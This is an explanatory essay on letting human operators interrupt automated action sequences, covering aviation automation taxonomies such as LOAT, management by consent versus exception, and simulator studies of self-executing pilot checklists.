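# Human Oversight of Automated Action Sequences: The Case for Letting People Interrupt

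## What does it mean to automate a sequence and keep the right to stop it?

An action sequence is a series of actions that a machine carries out without waiting for a new command before each one. An autopilot can fly an entire avoidance manoeuvre, for example, and an AI agent can edit a dozen files in a row. The operator is the person who supervises the sequence, whether a pilot, air traffic controller, driver or software user. In what European air traffic researchers call "medium-level automation of action sequence execution", the machine starts and runs the sequence, while the operator can watch all of it and stop it before it ends. The operator keeps a right to interrupt, meaning both the authority and the practical means to stop the sequence.

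Since the 1970s, engineers have graded such divisions of labour by level of automation, meaning how much of a given function the machine performs rather than the human. The grades are easiest to tell apart when the task stays the same.

### One checklist at five levels

Suppose an airliner springs a hydraulic leak in flight, and the remedy is a checklist of ten switch settings. (Real checklists also include notes, conditions and waiting times.) A pilot working by hand reads the first line in a handbook, finds the switch, moves it and goes back to the page for the next line. The pilot can interrupt the sequence at any point just by stopping.

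With step-by-step guidance, a screen presents the checklist lines and sensors detect when the pilot has moved the matching switch. The pilot still moves all ten switches. *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management* (Reitsma, 2025), a Delft dissertation, reports that the Boeing 787's electronic checklist handles many of its items this way. The European Level of Automation Taxonomy (LOAT) classifies this as D2 on its scale for actions, which runs from D0 (manual) to D8 (full automation).

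At D4 the pilot presses one button and the system moves all ten switches. Reitsma built a checklist of this kind for a flight simulator, with a start button, an option to stop it and a progress bar. The system took half a second per switch, so ten would take five seconds. A pilot who sees something wrong can stop the sequence and deal with the remaining switches by hand.

At D6, the system starts the sequence itself, and the pilot can watch the same progress bar and use the same stop control. At D8, the system also starts the sequence itself, but the pilot cannot follow or stop it while it runs. Reitsma recommends future research on D8 for system-management tasks that do not directly influence the flight path.

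The switch movements and the five seconds are the same at D4 and D6, but the pilot's state of mind differs when the first switch moves. At D4 the pilot has just pressed a button, and so knows that a sequence is running and roughly why. At D6 the pilot first has to notice the display, which will take some of the five seconds.

### Approval, veto and report

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale has ten levels, which describe how a human and a computer can share a task. In the wording that later authors made standard, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. The human still carries out the action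 at all four of these levels.

The computer begins to act at level 5, where it executes its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before executing it. At level 7 it acts first and must report afterwards. At level 8 it informs the human only on request, and at level 9 only if its own rules require it. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human.

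In the terms of supervisory work, the change from level 5 to level 6 is a move from management by consent, where the automation acts only after the operator approves, to management by exception, where it acts unless the operator stops it. The difference matters when the operator doesn't respond. If the pilot with the hydraulic leak is busy on the radio and does not answer, a system that needs consent leaves all ten switches alone and the fluid keeps draining, while a system that works by exception moves them, correctly or not.

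Designers' labels do not always follow this distinction. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) presents patterns for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats and reserves "human-approved execution" for safety-critical actions. Under that pattern, the system acts after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. By the definitions above, the countdown makes this management by exception, because the system acts even if the operator never looks at the screen. When a system is described as requiring human approval, it is worth checking what it does if no one replies.

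D4 mixes the two forms. The pilot consents once to the whole sequence, and then each switch moves unless the pilot intervenes. At D2 the pilot initiates every action, and at D6 the whole sequence runs by exception.

The ten-point scale does not express this mixture well, because it treats an action as a single event. The human can approve or veto beforehand and can read a report afterwards. A sequence also has a middle, with six switches moved and four to go, and the scale has no grade for what an operator may do there. (Sheridan himself later explained, in words that Canellas and Haga (2020) quote, that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".)

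### Four functions, four levels

The scale also bundles together different kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a machine can take over:

- information acquisition, or gathering the data;
- information analysis, or working out what the data mean;
- decision and action selection, or choosing what to do;
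- action implementation, or doing it.

Each function has its own range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can sit at a different point on each.

In the hydraulic example, sensors register the falling pressure (acquisition). The aircraft's alerting system combines the signals into a message that names the fault (analysis), and the matching checklist prescribes the remedy (decision selection). Moving the switches is action implementation. When Reitsma graded the electronic checklist of current aircraft on these four functions, he found the first three already highly automated and the fourth still manual, apart from the sensors that check the pilot's work. Such a cockpit therefore has no single level of automation. His own design automated more of the fourth function and left the others largely as they were.

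Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed criteria for choosing a level of automation. The main one was the effect on human performance, since they thought automation changes what people do and can burden them with new coordination work. The secondary criteria were reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. A ten-switch checklist and a missile launch might both count as action implementation, but they need not be automated to the same level, because a wrong action would have different consequences in each.

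The four-function model did not, however, come with a set of grades for each function. Save (2014), in *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, describes how his team met this gap while writing design guidelines for SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. The original ten points covered almost only decision and action selection. The team had to do considerable work to adapt them to the other three functions, including giving each a different number of grades.

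### How LOAT grades an action sequence

The result was LOAT, which Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg published in 2012. The team combined theoretical work with an analysis of 26 examples of automated functions in aircraft and ground systems, including automatic braking, an autopilot that follows a programmed route, and tools that warn controllers of converging flights. *Guidance Material for HP Automation Support* (Save, Tomasello and colleagues, 2012) compiles the raw material in a 218-page annex ("HP" stands for human performance). Contributors worked on behalf of Airbus and of the Italian and German air navigation services, so the taxonomy was based on equipment that its makers and users knew well.

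The evidence behind LOAT's grid is thinner than it looks. The grid has 28 cells, counting the manual grades, in columns A to D for the four functions. Twenty-six examples are very unlikely to have filled them all, even if some examples involve several functions, so some grades are probably based more on logic than on observed cases. Save describes the two extremes, fully manual and fully automatic, as somewhat rare in complex transport systems. He also found that the aircraft functions were dominated by action implementation, while the ground tools mostly gathered and analysed information. Column D, which covers action implementation, is therefore largely about cockpits, since pilots do more with their hands than controllers do.

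Reitsma reprints the definitions in an appendix to his dissertation. The table condenses those for column D.

| Level | Who starts the sequence | What the human can see | Modify, or only interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 Manual action and control | No automatic sequence; the human performs each action | Own actions | Full manual control |
| D1 Artefact-supported action implementation | As D0, with mechanical tools | Own actions | Full manual control |
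| D2 Step-by-step action support | The human starts each action; the system guides it or does part of it | Each action | Full control of each action |
| D3 Low-level support of action sequence execution | The human | Not specified, but the human keeps full control | Modify or interrupt |
| D4 High-level support of action sequence execution | The human | All of it | Interrupt only |
| D5 Low-level automation of action sequence execution | The system | All of it | Modify or interrupt |
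| D6 Medium-level automation of action sequence execution | The system | All of it | Interrupt only |
| D7 High-level automation of action sequence execution | The system | Part of it | Limited opportunities to interrupt |
| D8 Full automation of action sequence execution | The system | Nothing until it ends | Neither |

Modifying a sequence means changing it while it runs, for example by telling the system to skip the seventh switch and carry on with the eighth. An operator who can only interrupt must stop the whole sequence and take over the remaining steps. A sequence that can be modified is harder to design, because the remaining steps must still make sense after any change the operator might make. It is also harder to operate, because the operator needs to know which steps depend on which.

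From D4 to D5, the operator loses the decision to start the sequence but gains the power to modify it. The taxonomy ranks D5 higher because it gives more weight to who starts the sequence. A pilot might well care more about the power to modify it, and prefer a self-starting checklist that accepts corrections over one that the pilot starts but can only stop.

The action level also indicates little about how much the operator learns of the decision behind the action. In the standard example of D6, an autopilot flies a collision-avoidance manoeuvre by itself, and the system announces its decision (level C4 in the decision column). But LOAT also allows D6 with C5, where the operator learns of the decision only on request, or with C6, where the system does not announce it at all. The pilot could then watch ten switches move without knowing which fault the system was responding to. Watching every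 step is of limited use if the pilot doesn't know what the steps are for, so a description of a system as "D6" is incomplete without its level in column C.

LOAT is still used. Reitsma based his 2025 dissertation on it, and *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, a later scheme for assigning levels to tasks, treats it as an established method.

### What "medium" means

"Medium" in the name of D6 refers to the middle of the group D5 to D7, in which the system starts the sequence. It is easy to misread as the middle of the whole scale, or as an even split of the work between human and machine. At D6 the machine performs every action, including the first.

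The same arrangement ranks fairly high on the ten-point scale. It resembles level 6 if the system gives notice and leaves time for a veto before the first switch moves, and is closer to level 7 if the system starts and informs the pilot as it goes. D6 in the LOAT shares its number with level 6 only by coincidence. Its definition requires that the human can monitor and interrupt the sequence once it is running, but does not require a warning period.

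Laboratory researchers use a similar label for different arrangements. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) discusses "intermediary" levels as a way to keep operators involved and so improve their awareness of the situation. Those levels include arrangements in which the human and the computer both generate options or both help choose among them. An operator who helps choose is doing mental work that an operator at D6 is not. A finding that intermediate automation keeps people alert is therefore weak evidence for D6, and it may fit D3 or D4 better if the operator also chose the sequence.

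### Permission to stop and the ability to stop

LOAT records whether a human "can" interrupt, which has both a formal and a practical meaning. An operator can formally interrupt a sequence if the rules permit it and a control exists for doing so. Whether a particular operator can interrupt in practice depends on whether they could, at that moment, notice a problem, recognise it as one and reach the control before the damage is done.

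If the sequence moves one switch every half second, a pilot who spends three seconds finishing a radio call looks up to find six switches already moved. A working stop button can then prevent at most the remaining four moves, and it cannot reverse the first six. Stopping there may leave the hydraulic system half reconfigured, in a condition the checklist's designers never intended anyone to fly in. An interruption helps only if the system stops in a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without growing danger. Otherwise the pilot may be better off letting a doubtful sequence finish.

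Van Tuijn and colleagues concede that an override is not always possible. In their pattern for routine actions by uncrewed boats, the system acts by itself, informs the operator afterwards and allows an override "where physically feasible". A boat that has turned can turn back, though it loses some time. Some other actions cannot be reversed, so overriding them after execution has no effect.

Inattention can also limit an operator's ability to use the right to interrupt. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs whose holders have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in such jobs can drift out of the loop, which means that they no longer follow the process well enough to detect a fault or take over. Writers had used the phrase so loosely that a working group from Europe, North America and Japan tried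 to define it precisely for automated driving (Merat, 2019). Whatever the definition, an operator who is out of the loop still has the full formal right to interrupt.

The level alone therefore does not determine whether a person could stop a given sequence in time. A checklist that takes five minutes and one that takes five seconds can both be D6, but a pilot who looks away for ten seconds can still stop only the five-minute one.

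## Why choose this over step-by-step approval or full automation?

The argument for letting a machine run a sequence while a person can stop it is based on what machines do well, what their designers cannot know, and a claim about responsibility. It also includes objections to the two obvious alternatives, which are asking for approval at every step and giving nobody a way to stop the sequence.

### The premises

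Machines carry out known steps faster and more consistently than people do. Reitsma's simulated checklist needed half a second per switch, and a computer does not lose its place when a radio call comes in. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reviewed decades of research and listed other advantages that earlier writers had claimed, including smaller differences between individuals and relief from small errors. The review also includes two results that limit this premise. One researcher found that pilots had no less work at touchdown with an autopilot than when flying by hand. Another found that military intelligence analysts were more accurate with automated files than with manual ones, but no faster. Someone still has to set the machine up and check its output, which adds to the time a job takes. The premise is therefore safer for ten switches in a fixed order than for work that needs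 constant checking.

Designers cannot foresee every situation. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example from the Boeing 757, whose flight management computer stores the route and its altitude limits. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, the computer deletes the limits for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits wrong. But sometimes a controller only moves the aircraft to a parallel runway, and the computer deletes limits that still apply.

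Gawron gives a deadlier case. The designers of the DC-9's wind shear warning made it stay silent for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. In July 1994, an aircraft met severe wind shear during those seconds, 275 feet up, and crashed at Charlotte. Pilots have an easier task than designers because they only have to recognise an odd situation once it has arrived, though even that can be hard. Neither example shows that pilots foresee more than designers do.

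The person responsible for the outcome needs authority over it. Olson describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a pilot is legally and morally responsible for the flight but cannot override the machine, and he cites research from several fields that links this split to poor operation. This argument applies only while the pilot remains responsible, and a legislature could instead end the double bind by making the manufacturer responsible for what the automation does.

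People also need more than a stop button to have authority over an automated system. Olson points out that a system can be so complex that the pilot cannot judge its advice. In one study, pilots often followed risky route suggestions from a planning aid that had ignored where a storm was heading. Correcting a system can also be laborious. In another study, pilots of computerised cockpits reported problems with overriding the automation, and more than 75% of those problems involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control.

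Approving every step takes time and attention. If the pilot with the hydraulic leak takes two seconds to read and approve each of ten switch movements, a five-second sequence takes 25 seconds, and the pilot can do little else during that time. Olson notes that cockpit automation tends to save work during the cruise, when there is little to do, and to add work during departure and arrival. Approvals in an emergency would likewise add work when the pilot is already busy.

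Finally, if nobody can stop a sequence, nobody can fix an error the designers did not foresee before the sequence ends. Suppose the seventh switch would shut down the only hydraulic pump still working. A pilot at D6 who sees this coming can stop the sequence after the sixth switch, while a pilot at D8 finds out when the sequence has ended.

These premises support having a machine perform the steps while a person can halt them, but they do not favour D6 over D4. At D4 the pilot starts the whole sequence with one press, so the complaint about approving every step hardly applies. To prefer D6, one must also believe that the pilot may be too slow or too busy to press the button, and that waiting would do more harm than an occasional unwanted start. This is plausible when a collision is seconds away, but much less so for a slow leak.

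The argument also assumes that people will stop the right sequences. Imagine 1,000 automatic sequences, of which five are wrong. Pilots stop three of the five, and by mistake they also stop ten of the 995 that were right. If each error caught saves 100 units of damage and each mistaken stop costs five, the right to interrupt saves 300 units and costs 50. If a mistaken stop costs 50 units, the same pilots save 300 and cost 500. The numbers are invented, but they show that the case depends on how often people notice errors and how much harm a needless interruption does, and the premises settle neither. (For some systems the second sum is the realistic one, which is why designers sometimes withhold the right to interrupt.)

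### What pilots prefer

One advantage of management by consent over a stop button is that there is nothing to undo if the operator doesn't respond. This matters most when an action is irreversible. For example, a pilot who interrupts the discharge of a fire extinguisher can save at best part of the bottle, but refusing consent would have kept it full.

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation for *Automation management strategies* (2000). The pilots strongly preferred consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, when they were busy or when the task was not critical.

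Those conditions can conflict. A hydraulic leak adds time pressure and workload, which favours management by exception, but it is also critical, which favours management by consent. The survey covered automation in general, so pilots may feel differently about automated checklists.

Automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some time, which helps explain why they wanted to be asked first. Many also reported that overriding the automation was too difficult, too easy, or both. The complaints that it was too easy matter because a control that anyone can trigger by accident causes needless interruptions, as in the example above.

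### When consent breaks down

A year later, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested consent in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a conflict that a careful pilot should have noticed before letting the automation go ahead.

Olson and Sarter had already defined the two kinds of conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, as when a controller tells the crew to descend to an altitude above their current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an undesirable way. The computer that deletes altitude limits after a runway change is doing more than the pilot expects.

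The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have refused. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Olson's later review describes the habit behind these misses, which is that pilots in automated cockpits mostly look at particular instruments to confirm what they expect. A pilot who expects the altitude limits to stay in place therefore doesn't check whether they have been deleted.

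Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in automation. Pilots who were wary of the automation evidently still did not know where to look. According to Olson's review, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

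The experiment probably makes consent look better than it would be on real flights. Every descent in the experiment contained a conflict, but real conflicts are rare, and a pilot may approve hundreds of correct actions between them.

These results don't support management by exception, though. A pilot who misses a flaw when asked for approval is unlikely to catch it without being asked. The dissertation experiment offers some evidence of this. Pilots were less likely to notice the impossible "descent" to a higher altitude when the automation loaded the controllers' instructions into the aircraft's systems by itself. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some pilots lost time trying to diagnose the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty. They could see that something was wrong, as many pilots could not at the approval stage, but they did not know what to correct.

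Consent and exception both depend on a person detecting the problem, and the outcome is the same if the person misses it. With consent, the person can look before anything has happened, while with exception, the aircraft's behaviour may reveal the problem.

### The case for full automation

Speed is the best argument for leaving people out altogether. Gawron cites a NASA and industry workshop that identified close-range collision avoidance as a task automation can perform and humans cannot. Olson adds landing in very poor visibility, which demands more precision than a pilot can supply by hand. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot in those conditions therefore can't take over and must give it new instructions. A stop button is of limited value when the only alternative to the automation is a person who cannot do the job.

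The other argument for full automation is human error, which Olson says accounts for 65% to 85% of aircraft accidents. Removing people's chance to interfere should prevent some of these accidents. But the figure doesn't include the accidents that people prevented, and full automation would also remove their chance to prevent accidents. Olson also attributes many of the human errors to the way crews interact with automated systems, so more automation may create some errors while it removes others. Designers make errors too, and full automation would leave nobody to catch them.

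A study of air traffic control gives the argument some direct support. In *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels*, Homola compared three ways of resolving conflicts between aircraft: controllers working by hand, controllers working interactively with an algorithm, and the algorithm alone. He tested each at current, double and triple traffic levels, and the results suggested that automation had significant safety benefits. This is to be expected at triple traffic, which is likely to overload a controller long before it overloads a computer. However, the study did not test an algorithm that acts unless a controller stops it, so it shows that automation can outperform a person who has to resolve the conflicts, but not whether that person should keep a veto.

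### Two cases where a higher level served controllers worse

One reason to stop at a medium level of automation is that a higher level is sometimes the worse choice. Save's *Not all or nothing, not all the same* gives two examples from air traffic control.

The first concerns tools that predict conflicts between aircraft some minutes ahead. Some check for a conflict only when the controller asks, for instance before clearing an aircraft to climb. Others alert the controller automatically whenever they detect one, which puts them at a higher level of information analysis. Validation reports showed that the automatic alerts gave better support in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, the tools could not predict their paths as accurately, and the automatic version produced so many nuisance alerts that it became less useful. The on-request version still helped, and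 it bothered controllers less.

The other example is an arrival manager, a tool that helps controllers space aircraft on their way to an airport. One configuration gave coarse advice. A "G" beside an aircraft meant it needed to gain two minutes or more, and "LL" meant it needed to lose six or more. The other configuration gave an exact ground speed and an exact time to begin the descent. In principle, exact advice would produce a more orderly stream of traffic if controllers followed it strictly. At the trial site they often couldn't, because the terrain and airspace layout ruled out the ideal descent for some flights.

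The controllers preferred the coarse advice, which let them decide how to delay an aircraft by a few minutes. They could slow it or bring it down early in stages, whichever suited the traffic. When the advice was an exact speed, such as 286 knots, they could only follow it or ignore the tool.

Both examples concern information and decisions, and neither tool carried out any action, so they are not evidence about interrupting a sequence. The arrival manager example also rests on what controllers preferred, not on a measured gain in safety. Still, a sequence that an operator can stop but not modify, as at D4 and D6, offers much the same choice as the exact advice, since the operator must accept all of it or abandon the rest. If this resemblance holds, Save's example favours D3 or D5, where the operator can change the sequence as it runs.

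### What designers recommend

Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, made the best-known case for keeping automation under the pilot's authority. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he was responding to doubts within the industry. The trade association of American airlines had observed that people in the 1970s and early 1980s thought it right to automate as much as possible, but that accidents and incidents had since put this in question. Billings extended his ideas from the aircraft to the wider aviation system in *Aviation Automation* (1997).

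Billings thought the most important purpose of automation was to make aviation "more error resistant and more error tolerant". Error resistance means making mistakes harder to commit, and error tolerance means surviving those that people commit anyway. Letting pilots interrupt the automation improves tolerance of the machine's mistakes, but it also reduces resistance to human mistakes, because it gives pilots one more control to use wrongly. Billings's goal therefore isn't enough to determine whether a given sequence should have a stop control.

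He also lists desirable attributes of automation: accountability, subordination, predictability, adaptability, comprehensibility, simplicity, flexibility, dependability, informativeness and the two kinds of protection against error. Automation is subordinate only if the pilot is in command of it, and a pilot who can't tell what it is doing or will do next isn't really in command. Predictability, comprehensibility and informativeness therefore matter as much as the power to overrule. A D6 sequence that starts without explanation falls well short of this standard.

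Parasuraman and colleagues' criteria leave more room for judgement. They are stricter about automating high-risk functions, but a designer could apply them and arrive at D2 for one sequence and D8 for another.

None of these authors makes D6 a general rule. Save says that the highest possible level is not always the best and defends the crew's role in a collision-avoidance manoeuvre that the autopilot flies, but he wants designers to fit the level to the setting. Billings recommends subordinate and understandable automation, which D4 can provide at least as well as D6. The surveyed pilots would rather be asked first, but accept D6 when they are busy, hurried or dealing with something minor. The preference for interruptible automation is widely shared, but the preference for automation that also starts by itself is narrower and conditional.

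### Liking it and being safer with it

Operators consider more than safety alone when they choose how much to automate. Wahl, Evjemo and Lind (2023), in *Safe work practice*, interviewed 15 Norwegian airline pilots, who said they picked a level of automation to suit the weather, the complexity of the route and the competence of the crew. Some of the less experienced pilots were reluctant to fly by hand because it would inconvenience the captain. One captain preferred to let the automation fly after a 14- or 15-hour working day. These reasons are sensible, but courtesy and tiredness would lead a crew to use the autopilot whether or not it was the safest choice on that flight.

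Evidence on safety is harder to find. Billings reported in 1991 that American accident rates had stayed level or declined over ten years of flying highly automated airliners with two pilots. He also reported that after 1975, when airliners began to carry ground proximity warnings, there were far fewer crashes in which an aircraft under control hit the ground. These devices warn the crew that the ground is close, but the crew makes the aircraft climb, so this large and fairly clear gain came from automating information while a human performed the action. The accident rates cover whole fleets in which training, equipment and traffic were all changing at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the right to interrupt. Measuring that effect would require running the same sequences with and without the right to interrupt, and comparing the number of errors people caught with the number of good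 sequences they spoiled.

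## What happened when pilots used checklists that carry themselves out?

Airline pilots have tried the Delft checklist, the one with the start button and progress bar, in a simulator. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) compared it with a reproduction of the Boeing 787's electronic checklist, on which pilots move every switch themselves. (A "non-normal" event is anything that calls for a special checklist, from a faulty pump to an engine failure.) The experiment was small, but it matters more than a study of its size normally would because the researchers found only one earlier study that had considered automating the execution of checklists.

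### Which steps the automation took over

Working through a checklist involves more than moving switches, so the team sorted the items by type and decided whether the automation or the pilot should handle each type. The decision depended largely on whether the aircraft's sensors can detect that an item is complete. Engineers call an item closed-loop if the sensors can detect this, as with a pump switch, and open-loop if they can't, as with putting on an oxygen mask.

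| Type of item | Who handles it | On the pilot's shortened list? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, objectives and operational notes | The pilot reads them; there is nothing to carry out | Yes |
| Closed-loop items | Automation | No |
| Open-loop items | Pilot | Yes |
| Items that need confirmation, have a guarded switch or are irreversible | Pilot | Yes |
| Timers and calculations | Automation | No, apart from the calculated landing distance |
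| Closed-loop conditions, such as whether a light has gone out | Automation | No |
| Deferred items, which belong to a later checklist such as the one for the approach | Pilot, later in the flight | No |

The team could have automated many of the confirmed and guarded items, because sensors can detect them too, but chose not to. On a two-pilot flight deck, both pilots must agree aloud before either moves a thrust lever, an engine start lever or certain other controls. Some of these controls also have a guard, a cover that the pilot must lift first. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist* (Linskens, 2020), the master's thesis behind the experiment, gives the example of the switch that disconnects a generator from its engine. The switch needs spoken agreement, has a guard, and cannot be reversed in flight, because only maintenance staff can reconnect the generator.

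A stop button pressed a second late could not bring the generator back. The design has the pilot carry out all steps of these kinds by hand, and lets a sequence run only where a pilot could in principle put the switches back.

When a checklist contains steps that the automation can handle, the pilot presses a button to start them and can stop them while they run. A progress bar shows the fraction of steps completed and reads "Done" at the end. The pilot then completes the remaining steps. The list changes along the way because some items apply only if the sensors detect a particular condition.

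Reitsma classifies the design as D4 because the pilot starts the sequence, but it only partly meets the requirement that the human can monitor the whole sequence. The bar counts the steps but does not name them, and the shortened list leaves out the automated items. A pilot can open the full checklist or look at the switches. But a pilot who watched only the bar could see that seven of ten steps were complete but not which switch would move next, and would have little basis for deciding whether to stop the sequence.

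### The experiment

Fourteen pilots with Boeing 737 qualifications took part. The team discarded the data of one pilot in each group, leaving six with each checklist. The pilots sat in a 737 cockpit built largely from touchscreens, on a simulated flight from Almaty in Kazakhstan to Roshchino in Russia. They had to deal with the failure, choose where to land and answer occasional radio calls, but did not have to fly the aircraft.

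Each pilot faced an electrical failure and a hydraulic failure. In the electrical failure, a generator drive shaft broke. The backup generator was already out of service and the breakers that should have rerouted the power did not work, so part of the electrical system lost power. Warnings and 12 checklists appeared within about four seconds. In the hydraulic failure, a leak drained one of the three hydraulic systems at ten gallons a minute, which produced only one substantial checklist.

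The table gives the median for each group, with times in seconds.

| Measure | Electrical: by hand | Electrical: automated | Hydraulic: by hand | Hydraulic: automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the checklists | 729 | 501 | 322 | 187 |
| Total time until the checklists were complete | 833 | 602 | 349 | 240 |
| Time to choose an airport | 475 | 233 | 329 | 158 |
| Workload (0 to 150) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 |
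| Situation awareness (higher is better) | 18.5 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 16.5 |

Pilots with the automated checklist spent 31.3% less time on checklists in the electrical failure and 42.0% less in the hydraulic one, and they took about half as long to choose an airport. Their total time, which includes thinking and looking things up, was 27.7% and 31.0% shorter, but these differences were not statistically significant.

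It is hard to say how much of the gain came from moving the switches automatically, because the new checklist also calculated landing distances, ran the timers and hid irrelevant steps. When one checklist called for a two-minute wait, most pilots with the automation went on to another, while those working by hand tended to finish one checklist at a time. Linskens and colleagues compare their result with an experiment by Etherington and others, who shortened the checklists differently, by showing some of the information on diagrams of the aircraft's systems. That saved 25% and 30% in two failures. A good part of the Delft gain may therefore have come from giving pilots less to read.

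Faster decisions help only if they are as good as slower ones. In the hydraulic failure, continuing to Roshchino was safer than diverting to the nearer airport, which had only one usable runway. The pilots had to lower the landing gear manually and could not raise it again, so the extra drag would put other airports out of reach after a failed landing attempt. Two of the six pilots in each group diverted to the nearer airport anyway.

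In the electrical failure, the nearer airport had only an area navigation approach, which some of the pilots' airlines do not permit after such a failure. None of the 12 pilots considered whether they were still allowed to fly it. The automation saved time but made no visible difference to the quality of these decisions.

### What six pilots per group can show

The time savings are less certain than they sound. The p-values reported for checklist time and decision time lie between 0.033 and 0.046, and they match one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, to between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is reasonable for checklist time, because the team predicted it would fall, but they listed no such prediction for decision time.

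The groups also differed. The pilots with the automated checklist were younger on average (35 against 44) and had less experience (6,800 flight hours against 10,150), and two of them were captains, compared with four in the other group. Younger pilots might be quicker with touchscreens, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. Less experienced pilots might also be less aware of what a failure means, which would make automation look worse than it is.

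Linskens and colleagues predicted that situation awareness would stay the same, and they found no significant difference between the groups. But six pilots per group are too few to show that awareness stayed the same. The statistical test compares every pilot in one group with every pilot in the other, making 36 pairs. In each failure, one group scored higher in 23 of those pairs, and the medians indicate that it was the group working by hand. Even in a one-sided test, that group would have had to score higher in about 29 pairs for the difference to be significant, so an experiment this small would usually miss a moderate loss of awareness. The pilots also rated their own awareness after each scenario, so their ratings couldn't account for anything they had failed to notice.

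The workload scores are also inconclusive. Linskens and colleagues expected automation to reduce workload but found no significant change. They suggest that pilots experienced the same workload for a shorter time, which might mean less work overall. It might equally mean that the automation removed the easy tasks and left the demanding ones closer together.

Pilots accepted the new checklist about as readily as the old one, with median ratings of 8.0 and 7.5 out of ten. But all who used it wanted more feedback on what the automation had done. The team had deliberately shown as little as possible, assuming pilots would know from the context which switches were moving. Some pilots checked the flight deck afterwards to see the results, which used up part of the time they had saved.

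None of these results measures the value of being able to interrupt. Neither scenario, as the paper describes it, included a mistake by the automation, so the pilots had no wrong step to catch. They were also instructed to complete the checklists only through the automation. Linskens and colleagues set aside complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works, which Reitsma notes often takes a long time to develop. The experiment is reasonable evidence that pilots can finish a checklist faster when it runs by itself, and that they don't mind using this kind of checklist. Testing whether they would stop a bad sequence would require a scenario in which the automation makes a mistake.

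### Whether the checklist should ask first

In a 2011 experiment, the Delft pilots dealt with a series of failures and had no choice about who started the automation. The automation performed none, some or all of the tasks, and a computer voice gave the pilots varying amounts of information about what it was doing. They tended to rate their workload lower when the automation performed the tasks. When the researchers let them design their own version, almost all wanted the automation to do the work, and they wanted to keep the voice messages for at least some tasks. They split evenly on whether the automation should ask permission first.

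This preference for consent is weaker than the one Olson and Sarter found in their survey of airline pilots. The two results are compatible, because the surveyed pilots were more willing to do without consent when they were busy or short of time, as pilots often are during a failure. The even split still makes the designer's choice difficult, since either D4 or D6 would go against the wishes of about half the pilots.

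Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, tested a checklist that did start by itself. Four pilots each flew a simulated Airbus A330 alone, as if a colleague had become incapacitated, and the oil in one engine overheated during the cruise. The display showed a countdown beside the next item on the engine shutdown checklist, and when it ended, the system carried out the item unless the pilot had interrupted. The initial delays were five to ten seconds. Intervening switched off the whole system, so the pilot could stop the sequence but not modify it, much as at D6. While the pilot was in the seat, the system left them certain items, such as cutting off the engine's fuel.

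The pilots felt rushed because the checklist kept running when they wanted to talk to air traffic control, begin a descent and work out what was wrong before securing the engine. The checklist was also flawed because it did not set the remaining engine to its maximum continuous thrust before shutting down the other, and the aircraft drifted from its assigned altitude. At least one pilot noticed this, which gives some support for keeping a person able to object. However, the study analysed interviews and did not report how often pilots stopped the sequence.

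The countdown also caused problems. One pilot watched it run out and waited for the system to act before realising that the step was the pilot's to do. The pilots had supplied the timings themselves at workshops before the trials, but found them too short in the cockpit. It is probably difficult to judge how long a countdown should be when not also flying an aircraft. The participants suggested much longer delays, but one of them warned that a long delay draws a pilot into monitoring it "to the expense of almost everything else".

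They also suggested a button to start the automation when they were ready, which would turn D6 into D4. The trial tested an early prototype with four people. They saw no urgent need to shut the engine down, so waiting for them to start the automation would probably have done little harm. The study is therefore evidence against automatic starts in slow failures, but much weaker evidence about fast ones.

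### How many checklist items a machine could handle

Before the Delft team built its prototype, Reitsma estimated how much work such a checklist could save. He went through 159 checklists for the Boeing 737-800 and judged 36% of their 1,626 items suitable for automation. Adding the items that only send the pilot to another checklist or specify a wait brought the total to 39%. The average checklist would shrink from 6.5 items to four.

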